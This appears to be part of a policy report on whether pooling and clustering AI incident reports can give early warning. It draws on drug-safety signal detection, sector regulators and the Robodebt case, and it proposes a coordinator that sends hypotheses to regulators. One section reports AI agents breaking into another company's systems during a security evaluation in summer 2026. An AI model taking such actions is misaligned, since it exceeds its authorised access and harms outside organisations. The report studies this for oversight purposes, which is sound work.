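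Both histories probably understate what clustering could do, because they are famous cases, and a mechanism that nobody has yet recognised in scattered reports cannot be among those. But an unrecognised mechanism may also have produced no reports. There seem to have been no public accounts of patients harmed by the hospital algorithm before Obermeyer and colleagues published their study of it. Clustering can help only after several reports have appeared and before someone connects them, and nobody has measured how long this period usually lasts.

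### The summer 2026 disclosures

In a more recent case, one report quickly led to others. In summer 2026, an AI developer disclosed that its agents had broken into another company's systems during a security evaluation. According to Matias and Zhang, AI developers then quickly identified similar incidents at other firms, which nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, for Axios, that by late September OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents.

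Once the developers knew what to look for, they could search records they already held. Mandatory reporting seems to have contributed little. GovAI notes that the public learned about the incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, and disclosures by AI firms and the companies their agents had breached.

This is good evidence for sharing reports but weak evidence for clustering, because the developers were looking for a known pattern and did not need a program to group unlabelled reports. They also worked in the same industry and had detailed logs, whereas a hospital that read the same disclosure might have had no comparable records to search. The lead time cannot be calculated, because no one can know when the other developers would have found their incidents without the disclosure.

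### What drug safety has measured

Drug safety has more direct measurements of early detection than aviation. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) collects reports of suspected side effects from many countries in its EudraVigilance database. EMA's *Validation of statistical signal detection procedures in eudravigilance post-authorization data* (2010) examined whether statistical screening of those reports would have revealed problems earlier than the usual methods did.

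The researchers examined 191 products that had new side effects added to their official safety information between September 2003 and March 2007. Of the 532 additions, 405 were medically important. They screened with the proportional reporting ratio and required at least three reports for each flag.

| When screening flagged the side effect | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before the usual methods | 217 | 53.6% |
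| After the usual methods | 79 | 19.6% |
| Not during the study | 109 | 26.9% |

The 217 early detections had an average lead of 2.45 years. Screening also produced 1,561 flags that needed further evaluation, or 7.2 for each early detection. The researchers found no clear explanation for 77 of the 188 late or missed cases. They concluded that screening should supplement the established methods, not replace them.

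The study of drug reports is the best available evidence that pooled reports can give early warning, but its findings may not apply to AI incidents, which lack the standard product names and vocabulary of drug reports. The drug reports also all came from one sector. Because the study was retrospective, it shows when a flag would have appeared but not whether staff would have taken it seriously.

Farquhar tested pooling more directly in *Change-Point Detection Complements Disproportionality Analysis for Emerging Adverse Events in Established Drugs*, using Australian and American drug reports to look for sudden increases in reports of side effects that had led to action by Australia's regulator. The pooled data revealed the increases a median of eight quarters, or two years, earlier than Australian data alone, but the median gain over American data alone was zero. In 27 of 31 cases, the pooled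 and American data revealed the increase in the same quarter.

Australia would therefore have gained about as much by looking at the American database. Farquhar attributes the benefit to access to a larger database, not to combining the two. The same could easily happen with AI incidents. If analysts detect a problem in pooled health, finance and hiring records two years before they detect it in the health records, they might have detected it just as early in the finance records alone. They should compare the pool with its best single source, not only with the weakest.

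Voluntary reports can fail badly as an early warning, as they did with the painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx). The manufacturer withdrew it in September 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues (2018), in *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*, compared the World Health Organization's pool of voluntary reports with health records from four European countries.

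In the third quarter of 2000, the health records showed a strong link with heart attacks. The voluntary reports did not reach the usual threshold until the last quarter of 2004, after the withdrawal. About 93% of the heart attacks in those reports had happened before the withdrawal, but people reported them only after the risk became public. An analyst who sorted the reports by heart attack date would see a warning that nobody could have seen at the time.

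The health records did better partly because they included people who took the drug without having a heart attack, so the researchers could calculate a rate. They also did not depend on a doctor suspecting the drug. This is only one drug, chosen in hindsight, and the method did not correct for other differences between patients. Getting access to the records could also have taken six months to a year, but the health records would still have been about three years ahead.

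With rofecoxib, too, people had the warning but misread it. A clinical trial submitted to the US regulator in June 2000 found heart attacks in 0.5% of patients on rofecoxib and 0.1% of those on naproxen. People at first explained the difference by supposing that naproxen protected the heart.

Voluntary reports may be slowest to reveal unfamiliar problems, which are the ones pooling is supposed to find. *Factors Affecting the Timing of Signal Detection of Adverse Drug Reactions* compared six pairs of drugs and side effects in American data. A signal appeared 2 to 10 months after the drug went on sale if its label already mentioned the side effect, and after 19 to 44 months if it did not. Six pairs are too few to establish a general rule, but the difference makes sense because people are more likely to report a problem they have been told to expect. Similarly, a journalist who has heard of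 biased AI hiring tools will recognise another one more easily than a kind of AI failure that has not been named.

### The case for sector review

Sector bodies have advantages that a pool of public reports lacks. Some know how much people use a system, as the rofecoxib study and California's mileage data show, so they can tell a rising failure rate from rising use. They also employ people who understand the work. A doctor can see that an alert came too late to matter, and a bank examiner can judge whether a scoring variable is reasonable.

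Access to systems matters at least as much. Ezell and colleagues point out that developers and the organisations that use their products can collect comprehensive data on their own incidents, while outsiders depend on what someone chooses to publish. A regulator with legal powers can demand that data. But access does not guarantee detection. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents.

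A sector body may also be able to order a fix. The EMA's safety committee examined 453 possible drug problems after new European rules took effect in 2012, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Medicine product information changed 228 times*. Just over half of its recommendations changed the official information about a medicine. The committee took a median of five months to recommend action after confirming a problem, and in some cases it took five days. The people who run a public incident database can ask a company to change its product but cannot require it to.

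This advantage matters most when organisations already know about a problem. Australia's ombudsman could only make recommendations, and Robodebt's income averaging continued for another two and a half years, until a court case ended it. An earlier warning would have helped little unless someone had the power to compel action on it.

Sector review has serious weaknesses too. Many reporting rules predate modern AI, and *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) warns that some incidents may not trigger any of them. An AI system could do severe harm without leaking personal data, interrupting a service or making a suspicious transaction, and nobody would have to report it. In the false accusation cases, a bigger problem was that the organisation responsible for the sector also ran the faulty system. The Australian and Dutch agencies had expert staff,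 full access and the power to stop their systems, but they kept running them. An outside body would have been useful even if it knew much less.

### Dividing the work

Pooled review could suggest hypotheses for sector bodies to test, much as screening and expert assessment work together in drug safety. Several proposals for AI have a similar structure. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) describes a coordinator that would sort reports by severity and send them to specialist groups independent of the AI developers that submitted them. The scheme would cover only reports from inside AI developers and would begin as a voluntary pilot. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends sharing reports with agencies that have the relevant authority and expertise, and notes that these agencies need enough staff to review them.

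Income averaging is an example of how this might work across sectors. After the Michigan lawsuit, a coordinator could have told benefit agencies, tax offices and financial regulators in a short description that the system spreads people's income evenly over a period and treats any difference from what they reported as suspicious. Each could then have compared the system's figures with payslips in a hundred recent cases. A bank that averages the income of seasonal workers might have found a related problem in its loan decisions, even if none of its customers had complained.

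The test takes little work because the description is specific. A request like "Check your system for bias" would produce a lot of work and few clear answers. A coordinator would also have to limit how many hypotheses it sent, because busy regulators would soon stop reading them if there were too many. At the EMA's rate of 7.2 evaluations for each early detection, ten useful warnings would require 72 evaluations. AI incidents would probably require more, because reports of them are less consistent than drug reports.

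Clustering would play a fairly small part in this arrangement at first. Many of the best hypotheses would come from a single well-investigated case, as in Michigan or the summer 2026 disclosures. The coordinator could run a clustering program as well, and forward only the groups that passed the basic checks for duplicates, publicity and dependence on one source.

If organisations might ignore a warning, the coordinator could publish who received it and whether they responded. An agency could still refuse to run the test, but claimants, journalists and courts would know it had refused. Some warnings would have to stay confidential, such as those about security flaws that attackers could exploit.

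The arrangement could also supply the missing evidence on lead time. If the coordinator recorded the date and source of every hypothesis before sending it, and kept the records of those that turned out to be wrong, researchers could later compare hypotheses from clusters with those from single cases and with the sectors' own discoveries, without having to guess what an analyst might have noticed at the time.
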